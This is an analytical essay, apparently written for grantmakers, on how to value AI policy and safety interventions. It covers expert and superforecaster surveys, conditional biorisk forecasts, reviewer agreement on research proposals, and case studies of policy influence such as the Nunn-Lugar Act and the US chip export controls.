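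Ranking interventions therefore takes more kinds of information than ranking risks. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) proposes a method that weighs how much harm a policy would prevent, what it would cost, and what members of the public want. Experts assess the cost, but the estimate of harm prevented is a prediction from simulations with a large language model, not a measurement of observed effects. A funder would also need to know who is already paying for each policy.

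### Pricing one outcome in units of another

For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, to compare the value of different achievements. He kept 50 of the 61 responses. Most of the other 11 had failed a question that checked whether they understood the task.

A given sum matters more to someone who manages a small budget than to someone who manages a large one, so Alexander measured value in extra technical alignment researchers graduating from a training programme such as MATS. A respondent could say, for example, that a new AI journalist was worth two such researchers. The list included $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answer implied that this was worth eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher.

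Improving American AI policy by five percentage points came out equal to 13 technical academics. Counting each academic as five researchers, that is 65 researchers, or about $8.1 million. The same improvement also equalled 93 typical policy staff or slightly more than four extraordinary ones, so by this measure one extraordinary person was worth about 21 typical ones.

A funder who accepted these values could use them to judge whether a project is worth its price, though someone would still have to estimate what the project would achieve. If a think tank could improve American policy by five points for $3 million, it would deliver 2.7 times as much value as giving the same money to the good grantmaker. If it needed $20 million for the same improvement, the grantmaker would be the better choice.

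Readers objected to the $8.1 million figure. One called the results "extremely implausibly bearish on public policy", because the United States can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Another replied that the best AI think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million and seemed influential, so a grantmaker with $8 million might be able to buy such an improvement.

Part of the trouble was the wording. Alexander defined a five-point improvement as moving the centre of the distribution of possible policies from the 50th-percentile outcome to the 55th, by the respondent's own idea of a good outcome. The value of that shift depends on how widely the respondent thinks policy could vary. A person who expects Congress either to pass strict licensing or to do nothing may see a large gap between the two percentiles, while someone who expects minor variations on current law will see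 almost none. They could give very different answers even if they agreed on the value of any particular law. One commenter who read the definition gave this reason for preferring 32.5 people making good explanatory videos, which the survey had rated as equally valuable.

The researcher used as the unit was also a typical graduate, "at the center, not the margin", rather than the one the next dollar would fund. One commenter estimated that an extra place at MATS costs a fifth to a quarter of the $100,000 to which Alexander had rounded a researcher's value, or $20,000 to $25,000. Another objected that the last person admitted is weaker than the median one, and that other institutions had already paid for part of that person's preparation. The first commenter replied that mentors choose by different criteria and that an extra place sometimes brings in an extra mentor, so quality falls less than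 one might expect.

Alexander recommended the figures only as a very rough starting point. They are probably also out of date, because Coefficient Giving expected to commit about six times as much in 2026 as in 2024. With more money available, another $1 million for a grantmaker is likely worth fewer than eight researchers.

### Forecasting the risk with and without a measure

The Forecasting Research Institute has applied conditional forecasts to AI and biological risk. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate probability forecasts. All participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

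The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, but raised the estimate to 1.5% when asked to assume that LLMs could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. By the panel's own reasoning, the higher figure already applied before the study came out.

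To test two safeguards, Williams and colleagues set up a separate scenario in which AI has enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The specialists' median estimate of annual risk was 1.25% without the safeguards and 0.4% with both, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points. One safeguard is for the developers of the most capable models to keep the weights private and defend against jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get around a model's restrictions. The other is for major economies to require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The earlier 1.5% estimate comes from a different scenario, so it is not the baseline for this reduction.

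A funder can turn the reduction into a marginal value by adding some assumptions. An epidemic in this study kills at least 100,000 people, so a reduction of 0.85 points prevents at least

0.0085 × 100,000 = 850 expected deaths a year.

Suppose a $1 million grant adds two percentage points, for one year, to the chance that both safeguards are in force. It prevents 0.02 × 850 = 17 expected deaths, at about $59,000 each. If the influenza scenario has a one-in-ten chance of coming true, and the safeguards do nothing otherwise, the grant prevents 1.7 expected deaths, at about $590,000 each.

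The number of deaths per epidemic matters just as much. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, models an increase in the annual risk of a terrorist-caused epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6% and equates that increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year. That implies around two million deaths per epidemic. Using that figure lowers the cost per death prevented from $590,000 to about $29,500.

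The report also equates the 10,000 deaths with $120 billion in damages, or $12 million per death. The MIT-led study set the threshold of catastrophe at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which works out to $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms on their scale may not be equivalent. Funders who convert such answers into dollars should choose their own value for a life and apply it throughout.

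In conditional forecasts, the difference between two medians can mislead. Suppose three specialists put the risk at 0.5%, 1% and 2% without a safeguard and, in the same order, at 0.5%, 0.9% and 0.1% with it. The median falls from 1% to 0.5%, which suggests a benefit of 0.5 percentage points. But the individual estimates of the benefit are 0, 0.1 and 1.9 points, with a median of 0.1 and a mean of about 0.67. Researchers should calculate each person's difference before combining the answers.

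Respondents may also treat the measure as evidence about the world. If governments usually make screening compulsory only after a frightening attack, a forecaster told to assume compulsory screening may infer that such an attack has happened and raise their estimate of the risk. The forecast would then understate the benefit of screening. Williams and colleagues partly avoided this by fixing the AI capability first and then asking about safeguards, so that participants compared similar worlds.

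Finally, the 0.4% applies to both safeguards together. If screening alone would bring the risk down to 0.5%, a funder who paid for work on jailbreaking in a country that already had screening would reduce the risk by a further 0.1 percentage points. The order in which governments and companies adopt measures can therefore change the marginal value of each, although their total value stays the same.

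### How the choice of experts shapes the answer

In the GovAI survey, company staff agreed with the proposed practices more strongly than academics did, with averages of 1.54 and 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. GovAI chose respondents for their knowledge of safety and governance, and several of those named from Google DeepMind, such as Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna, work on safety. Marketing or product managers might have answered differently, so the result does not mean that AI companies want more rules than universities do.

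The named respondents also include Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and one of its advisers, Carl Shulman. A funder that treats such a survey as outside opinion may partly be reading the views of its own staff or of people it funds.

Panels with few industry members have the opposite bias. The European Policy Delphi had two industry respondents in its first round and one in its second. In the second round, 80% of respondents disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation. Ojanen and colleagues warn that the mix of participants may have increased the apparent faith in formal regulation. In the study by Uuk and colleagues, 7.9% of the specialists came from industry. Industry respondents might have known more about what each measure would cost, but they would also have had a reason to exaggerate it.

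People who accept an invitation to a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who ignore it. Saeri and colleagues could track responses for two of their four recruitment channels, where 163 of 826 invited people completed the survey. In another channel, people nominated themselves through a public form. Participants estimated the severity only of risks in their own areas, which may have especially concerned them. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by the specialists' severity scores, but eighth when each panel member picked three greatest concerns from the full list.

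People with different kinds of expertise can also give different estimates. Parry, Williams and colleagues (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*) surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists about a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks. The median virologist predicted that 40% of novices with access to LLMs would complete the three main tasks, while the median superforecaster predicted 16%. The groups were small, so the exact gap is uncertain.

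The 77 participants disagreed more about the risk of an outbreak in 2028 that caused 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, which is 200 times as high. If a safeguard halves the risk, a grant that prevents 200 deaths by one person's estimate prevents one death by another's. A funder who sees only the median would miss this disagreement. Parry and colleagues found much narrower ranges in a second survey, after participants had learned the trial's results and seen each other's forecasts.

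The choice of panel does not always matter much. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 study, compares academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Agreement across different groups is more informative than agreement within one, although the groups may all have relied on the same news and official forecasts.

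Funders can also divide the question among people who know different parts of it. For the reporting rule, safety engineers and aviation regulators could estimate how many accidents an enforced rule would prevent, but they probably know little about the ministry. Its former lawyers could judge the chance that a ready-made draft would change the bill, and the people who run the regulator's budget could say whether the regulator would have staff to read the reports. The funder could then see which answer the value of the grant depends on most.

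## How accurate and consistent expert judgments are

Funders can test expert judgments for accuracy, by comparing forecasts with what happened, and for agreement, by checking whether different experts, or one expert answering twice, give the same answer. Funders ultimately care about accuracy, but they can check it only where there is an outcome to observe, and nobody can observe how many accidents a country would have had without its reporting rule. Agreement is much easier to measure. Opposite answers show that at least one is wrong, but experts who agree can still be wrong.

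### Forecasts checked against events

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. In September 2025 the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the forecasts with the results for the 38 questions that had been resolved by then. Four of those questions were about how well AI would do on tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results.

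| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. The four results all depend on how fast language models improve overall, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

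The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million and the median expert expected 0.60 million.

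Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

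The no-change rule does well when most questions are about unlikely events, as many policy questions are. Suppose a legislature considers 20 AI bills and passes one. A forecaster who gives every bill a 5% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0475. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and result, so 0 is perfect. Another forecaster, who gives two bills a 50% chance each, one of which passes, and the rest no chance, scores 0.025. Both scores look excellent compared with the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but only the second forecaster has helped a funder choose which bill to work on.

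The institute also found correlations close to zero, for every risk, between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100. A funder therefore cannot settle a dispute about long-run risk by siding with whoever was more accurate on near-term questions. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030.

### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

Forecasters made the opposite error about how much AI would help people do practical work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several LLMs from summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The novices had eight weeks to attempt three laboratory tasks that are part of reconstructing a virus. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters beforehand what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

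| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity specialist's estimate fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, were furthest from the result, although Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small.

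The trial was also small. The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of LLMs runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, which still rules out an effect as large as the 15-point gap between the two overall medians.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters returned, learned the result and re-estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best went from 0.18% to 0.10%. Their lower figures may reflect better judgment, but their estimates still varied widely.

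A funder who raised every forecast to correct for the experts' excessive caution about AI in the tournament would have made the laboratory forecasts worse. People may underestimate how fast AI's test scores rise and overestimate how much higher scores translate into practical help, which would explain both results. If so, the specialists in the biological-risk study may have overreacted when they raised their risk estimate fivefold on the assumption that a model matched virologists on a test. But this explanation rests on one trial, in which novices used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

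### A continuing panel

The institute now runs a three-year Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers in August and September from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people from industry and think-tank staff.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The result of one question can't show whether 60% was a good estimate, so the panel's accuracy can be judged only over many questions.

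The Forecasting Research Institute repeats survey questions to see how people revise their views as AI improves. In Wave 8, its panel for the first time answered a question from Wave 1 again, on how AI will affect society by 2040 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). In Wave 10, which covered benefits, panelists linked rapid progress to a ten-year rise in life expectancy, but nobody can check that forecast for a long time (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). Wave 9 is more useful to a policy funder because it asked when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model, a question that could resolve soon (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*).

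### Agreement about research proposals

Grantmakers spend more time comparing proposals than forecasting events. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experienced AI safety researchers agree on such comparisons. Ten researchers scored 135 Claude-written proposals for empirical safety projects from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked whether members of the other pair shared each researcher's preference between two proposals.

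Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, overall agreement was 49%. It reached 68% only for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which were fewer than one in five. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred answer on those pairs 77% of the time.

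A funder deciding where to put the next dollar rarely faces such clear cases, because the best applications get money anyway and the worst get none. The difficult choices are between proposals of similar quality near the funding bar, where agreement is probably closer to 53% than to 77%.

Agreement of 53% does not make each researcher's judgment worthless. If each one independently picks the better proposal with probability *p*, two of them agree with probability

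*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

An agreement of 53% then corresponds to a *p* of about 0.62, and 77% to about 0.87. If each reviewer is right 62% of the time, the majority of three would be right 68% of the time and the majority of five 72%. These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. If they share a wrong belief, they may agree often and still choose badly. The ten researchers all came from one fellowship and one research centre, so they probably share some beliefs.

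Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Careful reading and conversation can fix such problems. Talking may not settle two other kinds of disagreement. In another 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

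The organisers of the 2022 tournament had hoped that team discussion and cash prizes would bring experts and superforecasters together, but the two groups did not converge, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts. In LEAP, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. The outbreak forecasts converged only after the participants had seen a trial result.

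In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers scored 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. On average, two scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different applications. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were looking for small differences among good proposals, much as a funder does near its funding threshold.

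### Whether AI models could do the judging

If AI models could judge proposals well, a funder short of grantmakers could have every application read many times. Baig and colleagues tested models on 92 pairs of proposals. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, and most others were near 50%. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten points, so the ranking is not reliable.

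A reader on the LessWrong page for *TASTE* asked about web search and doubted that the test allowed enough resources for a considered opinion. The labels in *TASTE* are also opinions, whereas *TasteVal* (2026) uses experimental results to decide which research judgment was right. The best model beats the expert baseline in *TasteVal*, so models may judge research better than *TASTE* suggests on questions that experiments can settle.

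Policy research rarely provides such a result. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) comes closest, with a test in political economy. It found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. A funder could reasonably use a model to find flaws in a proposal's methods, but should be more careful about asking it which topic matters most.

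### Tests for judgments that never resolve

Even where no outcome will ever settle a question, funders can use some partial tests.

A funder can turn the signs of failure in a theory of change into near-term questions with set dates, such as whether the grantee will meet the bill team within six months, whether the published bill will contain a reporting clause, and whether the first budget will include staff. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends choosing indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with each other, so that each adds information. A grantmaker who forecasts these steps well has shown some knowledge of the ministry, but this is little evidence that they can estimate how much harm the rule prevents, because the tournament did not find a link between short-run accuracy and long-run views.

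Consistency checks can reveal errors in expert judgments. Suppose a grantmaker says that a draft rule is worth four surveys of regulators and that a survey is worth two conferences. The draft should then be worth eight conferences. If the grantmaker says three when asked directly, at least one answer is wrong. The error can change the decision if the draft costs as much as five conferences, because the draft is a better purchase than the conferences at a value of eight but a worse one at three.

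In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Nuño Sempere asked six researchers from the effective altruism movement to compare the value of 15 research documents. Their answers differed widely from one another, and the same person often gave different answers when Sempere posed similar comparisons in different ways.

Estimates should also be consistent over time. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an outbreak at 0.3%, and would raise it to 0.7% if a new laboratory trial found that AI helped novices a lot. If the forecaster gives that finding a one-in-five chance, the other possible findings should lower the estimate to 0.2% on average, because 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3. A forecaster who would raise the estimate after that finding but never lower it after any other is being inconsistent, whatever the true risk is, though consistent estimates can also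 be wrong.

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, a method that gives forecasters quick feedback on questions without a known answer. The organisers randomly divide people with strong forecasting records into two teams. Each team estimates, for example, how much a reporting rule would reduce accidents, and predicts the other team's median estimate. The organisers score the predictions as soon as both teams have answered. If the teams take the task seriously and cannot collude, each forecaster's best strategy is to work out what other careful people would conclude, which usually means looking for the right answer. Karger and colleagues report that on questions with known answers, reciprocal scores correlate highly with accuracy, at least in the short run.

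Scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's forecasts is an imperfect substitute for scoring them against real outcomes. In the 2022 tournament, two teams of superforecasters could have almost perfectly predicted each other's tiny probability of an AI winning a mathematics Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and both would have been badly wrong.

Forecasting survey results are also easy to misinterpret. LEAP asked its panelists what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The institute that runs LEAP first reported the answers as probabilities, turning an average answer of 23% for "rapid" into a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, and expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, would also answer 23%. The blogger titotal explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but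 important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

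## Retrospective case studies of policy influence

Evaluators can study an existing law and ask whether research helped bring it about, whereas nobody can yet check an expert's estimate of what a future reporting rule would achieve. Enough of these studies would show how often a ready-made draft changes what officials do. The incident-reporting example relied on a guess for this figure. Because nobody can rerun the decision without the research, evaluators have to reconstruct what happened from documents and the memories of people who were there, many of whom have a reason to favor a particular account.

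### Working backwards from a decision

*Contribution analysis* starts from the theory of change and checks each link against evidence. For the reporting rule, the evaluator would look for emails showing that the bill team received the draft, then compare successive versions of the bill. They would investigate other possible causes of the rule, such as an accident or a similar law abroad, just as carefully. They would then write an account of what the research contributed, which sceptics would try to refute.

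*Process tracing* examines a single decision in detail. The evaluator works out what evidence should exist if each explanation were true, then looks for it. If a researcher's draft shaped a bill, the team writing the bill must have had the draft before it wrote the relevant clause. If the ministry copied a neighbouring country's law instead, the clause may repeat that law's unusual phrases.

Interviews can fill gaps in the documents. The best people to interview saw the decision being made and have no stake in the grantee's reputation, and some of them should be people who opposed the rule. It helps to ask where a clause in the rule came from before mentioning the grantee's report, because an official who hears the title first may agree out of politeness that it was useful.

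Some researchers doubt that evaluators should credit a policy change to particular studies at all. Toomey, Marder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the language of research impact* that universities should recognise contributions to a wider effort, because pressure to prove a direct causal link tempts researchers to over-claim. This is a reasonable way to treat academics, but a funder still needs to know what would have happened without the research. If a rule would have passed on the same day in the same form without a report, the report had no counterfactual impact on the rule, even if it contributed to it.

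### How far one piece of evidence should move the estimate

Process tracers can use Bayes' rule to decide how much a finding should change the odds that a report mattered. They multiply the initial odds by the probability of seeing the evidence if the report mattered, divided by the probability of seeing it if the report did not.

Suppose the evaluator starts at a 20% chance that the report mattered, which is odds of 0.25. The evaluator then finds the report's text in the bill. The probability of finding it there is 0.5 if the report mattered and 0.05 if it did not, so the likelihood ratio is 10. The new odds are 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, which is a chance of 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 71%.

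A citation at a hearing is much weaker evidence, since legislators cite many reports that change nothing. If the probability of a citation is 0.9 when the report mattered and 0.6 when it did not, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the chance that the report mattered rises only to about 27%.

Failing to find something is also evidence. The table adds a third check, whether the drafters had a copy before they wrote the clause. The probabilities are all invented, and each row starts at 20%.

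| Evidence | Probability if the report mattered | Probability if it did not | Chance if found | Chance if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the bill | 0.5 | 0.05 | 71% | 12% |
| Citation at a hearing | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| Copy with the drafters beforehand | 0.95 | 0.4 | 37% | 2% |

Political scientists call matching text in a paper and a policy a *smoking gun*, because finding it nearly settles whether the paper influenced the policy, but not finding it proves little. Checking whether the drafters had a copy of the paper is a *hoop test*. If they didn't, influence is almost ruled out, but if they did, it is only still possible.

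The answer depends heavily on the 0.05 chance that the text would appear in the bill without the report's influence. If the report and the bill could both have borrowed from the same foreign law, that chance might be 0.25. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 2, and the probability that the report influenced the bill would fall to 33%. Distinctive proposals are therefore easier to trace than general ones.

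Evaluators can multiply the two ratios only if the findings are independent, in which case the combined ratio is 15 and the chance is 79%. A senator defending a clause taken from a report will probably cite it, so the citation adds little evidence once the evaluator has traced the clause to the report.

Case studies need to define precisely what it means for a report to have "mattered". Matching text is good evidence that a report shaped the wording of a rule, but much weaker evidence that there would have been no rule without the report.

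### The study behind the Nunn-Lugar Act

The Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991 committed American defence money to securing and dismantling Soviet nuclear weapons. The best-known account of its origins begins with *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study by Ashton Carter and colleagues at Harvard. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) credits the study, which the foundation had funded, with leading to the Act.

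The historian Benjamin Soskis compared the published accounts. Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, relied on documents and recollections that he found through a web search, and did no interviews of his own. The main events of 1991 were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August | After a failed coup in Moscow, Representative Les Aspin proposes $1 billion in humanitarian aid. Senator Sam Nunn meets Gorbachev and comes home wanting to help secure the weapons. |
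| About 24 October | The Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy asks a group of senators for help with storing and dismantling weapons. |
| 13 November | Nunn and Aspin withdraw a joint proposal for lack of support. |
| 19 November | Carter briefs Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, then starts drafting a bill with three of their staff. |
| 21 November | Carter repeats the briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. |
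| 25 November | The Senate passes the new proposal by 86 votes to 8. |
| 12 December | President Bush signs it. |

Several accounts treat the withdrawn proposal as a kind of control. It failed, but 12 days later the Senate passed a successor with many of the same provisions. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen Senate opinion change so abruptly, and wrote that Carter's analysis had persuaded their colleagues.

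It is a poor control, because several things changed at once. Lugar, a Republican, joined Nunn, a Democrat. The sponsors concentrated on weapons after critics had attacked the earlier proposal as aid to the Soviet Union. Soviet visitors were also in Washington asking for help until about 15 November. One American arms-control expert told the political scientist Sara Kutchesfahani that nothing would have happened without Russian involvement. In an interview with the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Lugar recalled an appeal for money and technicians to take down missiles, and called it "a significant motivation", though not the only one. However, the deputy minister had appealed for help three weeks before the first proposal collapsed, so Soviet appeals were not enough on their own.

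Bargaining is another rival explanation. Carter and his colleague William Perry wrote that not all the senators at the breakfast gave their support solely because of the weapons problem, and that Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about what he saw.

The strongest evidence of influence is Carter's part in the drafting, since he sat down with the staff on the day of the briefing. But those staff were already working on a similar scheme, so his presence is better evidence that he influenced the bill's content than that the bill depended on him. Later praise is weaker evidence, because a grateful politician would probably praise a helpful funder whether or not the bill could have passed without it. Open Philanthropy quotes Nunn saying in 1995 that the report had an "astounding effect", and a speech on the web page for NTI's *Nunn-Lugar Award for Promoting Nuclear Security* describes Carnegie's role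 as "indispensable".

The witnesses also disagree on details. Nunn remembered the report arriving in early November, with three or four weeks to build a consensus. Carter and Perry put the first briefing in Nunn's office, while the senators put it in Lugar's. Carter and Perry date the Senate vote three days later than the table does. None of this changes the story much, but it is a reason to be cautious about recollections where no document exists.

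Soskis concluded that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the report, though almost certainly not as fast. Congress was days from its recess, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist two weeks after Bush signed the bill. The report's counterfactual impact was therefore mostly that the programme started earlier, when control over the weapons was unusually fragile. That could be very valuable, but crediting the report with all 7,514 warheads the programme had eliminated by December 2009 would probably overstate its impact, because a law passed in 1992 might also have eliminated most of them.

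Evaluators should also count the cost of everything that made the briefing possible. In 1983, Carnegie started its programme on avoiding nuclear war, and the MacArthur Foundation made seven grants to the Brookings Institution between 1984 and 1989, the last worth $5 million. A former member of Harvard's team said that ideas and legislators might never have connected without existing relationships. A funder who divides the benefit by the cost of one study will overestimate the value of funding another.

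### CSET and the chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had called for tighter controls on both. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, describes these researchers' move into government. By 2021 Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had joined the Biden administration, along with Jason Matheny, who had led CSET. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy.

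Saif Khan's career shows how a researcher can bring their work directly into government. His CSET profile lists his work on semiconductors and his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. According to his Institute for Progress profile, he worked on semiconductor policy at the White House and later advised the Secretary of Commerce.

The case becomes clearer when the policy is split into parts, because each has a different rival explanation.

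| Part of the policy | Link to CSET | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting chipmaking machines | CSET authors proposed it and then worked on it in government | The first Trump administration had already pressed the Netherlands to restrict the most advanced machines |
| Restricting AI chips | CSET authors proposed tighter control of chips | A commission set up by Congress also recommended export controls in 2021 |
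| Covering goods made abroad | No clear link | The Commerce Department had used the same legal tool against Huawei in 2020 |
| Acting in October 2022 | No clear link | Nvidia was about to start full production of a stronger chip, and talks with allies were slow |

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), in the second row, is the rival that most complicates the case for CSET's influence. Its head of research, Chris McGuire, also joined the administration. Gregory Allen, an analyst at another Washington think tank, named CSET and NSCAI as the two most influential institutions outside government on this question.

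The authors' later government jobs are also weak evidence that their reports influenced the policy. Officials had already told the new team during the transition to begin work on controls for chipmaking machines, and Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, backed the plan. Leaders who already wanted controls would naturally hire people who had written in favour of them. In that case, the reports helped their authors get jobs in which they worked out the policy's technical detail, but the decision to confront China came from above. Comparing the rule's thresholds and equipment lists with CSET's proposals would be a better test, especially where CSET's and NSCAI's recommendations differed.

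Critics of the controls also see outside influence. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls to Washington's interest in technological "choke points" and to the idea of governing AI through computing hardware, which people concerned with AI alignment had popularised. Critics have no reason to flatter think tanks, but they may exaggerate the power of the people behind a policy they oppose.

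CSET's work probably made the chip export controls more detailed and helped officials design them sooner. The evidence does not show that the United States would have left Chinese access to chips unrestricted without it. It is also unclear whether the controls did good. Nvidia soon designed modified chips that it could still sell to China, and the US government banned those a year later. China retaliated by restricting exports of important minerals. A funder who thinks the controls made conflict more likely would have to count CSET's influence as harmful.

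### Dividing credit between groups

Suppose one group drafts the reporting rule and another persuades legislators to pass it. The rule is worth 100 units of good, and neither group can achieve anything alone, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100 units. Adding the two impacts gives 200 units for a rule worth 100.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s, avoids this double counting. It averages what each group adds over every order in which the groups could have arrived. Whether the drafters or the persuaders come first, the first group adds 0 and the second adds 100. Each group's average is therefore 50, and the shares add up to 100.

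The shares can also be unequal. If the drafters alone could have achieved a weaker rule worth 20, they add 20 if counted first and 100 if counted second, an average of 60. The persuaders add 0 if counted first and 80 if counted second, an average of 40.

Choosing between counterfactual impact and Shapley value can change a funding decision. In the case where neither group can succeed alone, suppose that each costs as much as another project that would do 60 units of good. Two funders who each use the counterfactual impact of 100 will both pay, together giving up 120 units to gain 100. If they had used the Shapley values of 50, neither would have paid. But if the persuaders are already funded and will go ahead regardless, a funder who supports the drafters gives up 60 units and gains 100, so it would be a mistake to refuse because the drafters' Shapley value is only 50.

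The opposite problem arises when either group alone would have been enough. Each then has a counterfactual impact of zero, because the other would have succeeded without it, but its Shapley value is still 50. This may describe CSET and NSCAI if the administration needed only one credible set of proposals, in which case funding a third set would have added nothing.

Counterfactual impact is the right measure of the next dollar's value, given the funder's best guess about what everyone else will do. Shapley values are more useful for funders who plan together, or who want to divide credit afterwards without counting the same law twice.

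Shapley values also depend on how the evaluator counts the participants. If Harvard's experts and the senators were both necessary for the Nunn-Lugar Act, each group gets half the credit. If the evaluator adds Carnegie's president, who arranged the meeting, as another necessary participant, the senators' share falls to a third, although the events are the same.

### Picked successes and whole programmes

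Open Philanthropy gave CSET a grant in 2019 and cited Nunn-Lugar as an example in a 2020 article. Funders can learn what is possible from their field's greatest successes, but not what a typical grant achieves. If a foundation makes 50 grants of $1 million, and one leads to a law worth 1,000 units while the rest achieve nothing, the average is 20 units per grant, but someone who reads only the case study of that law sees 1,000.

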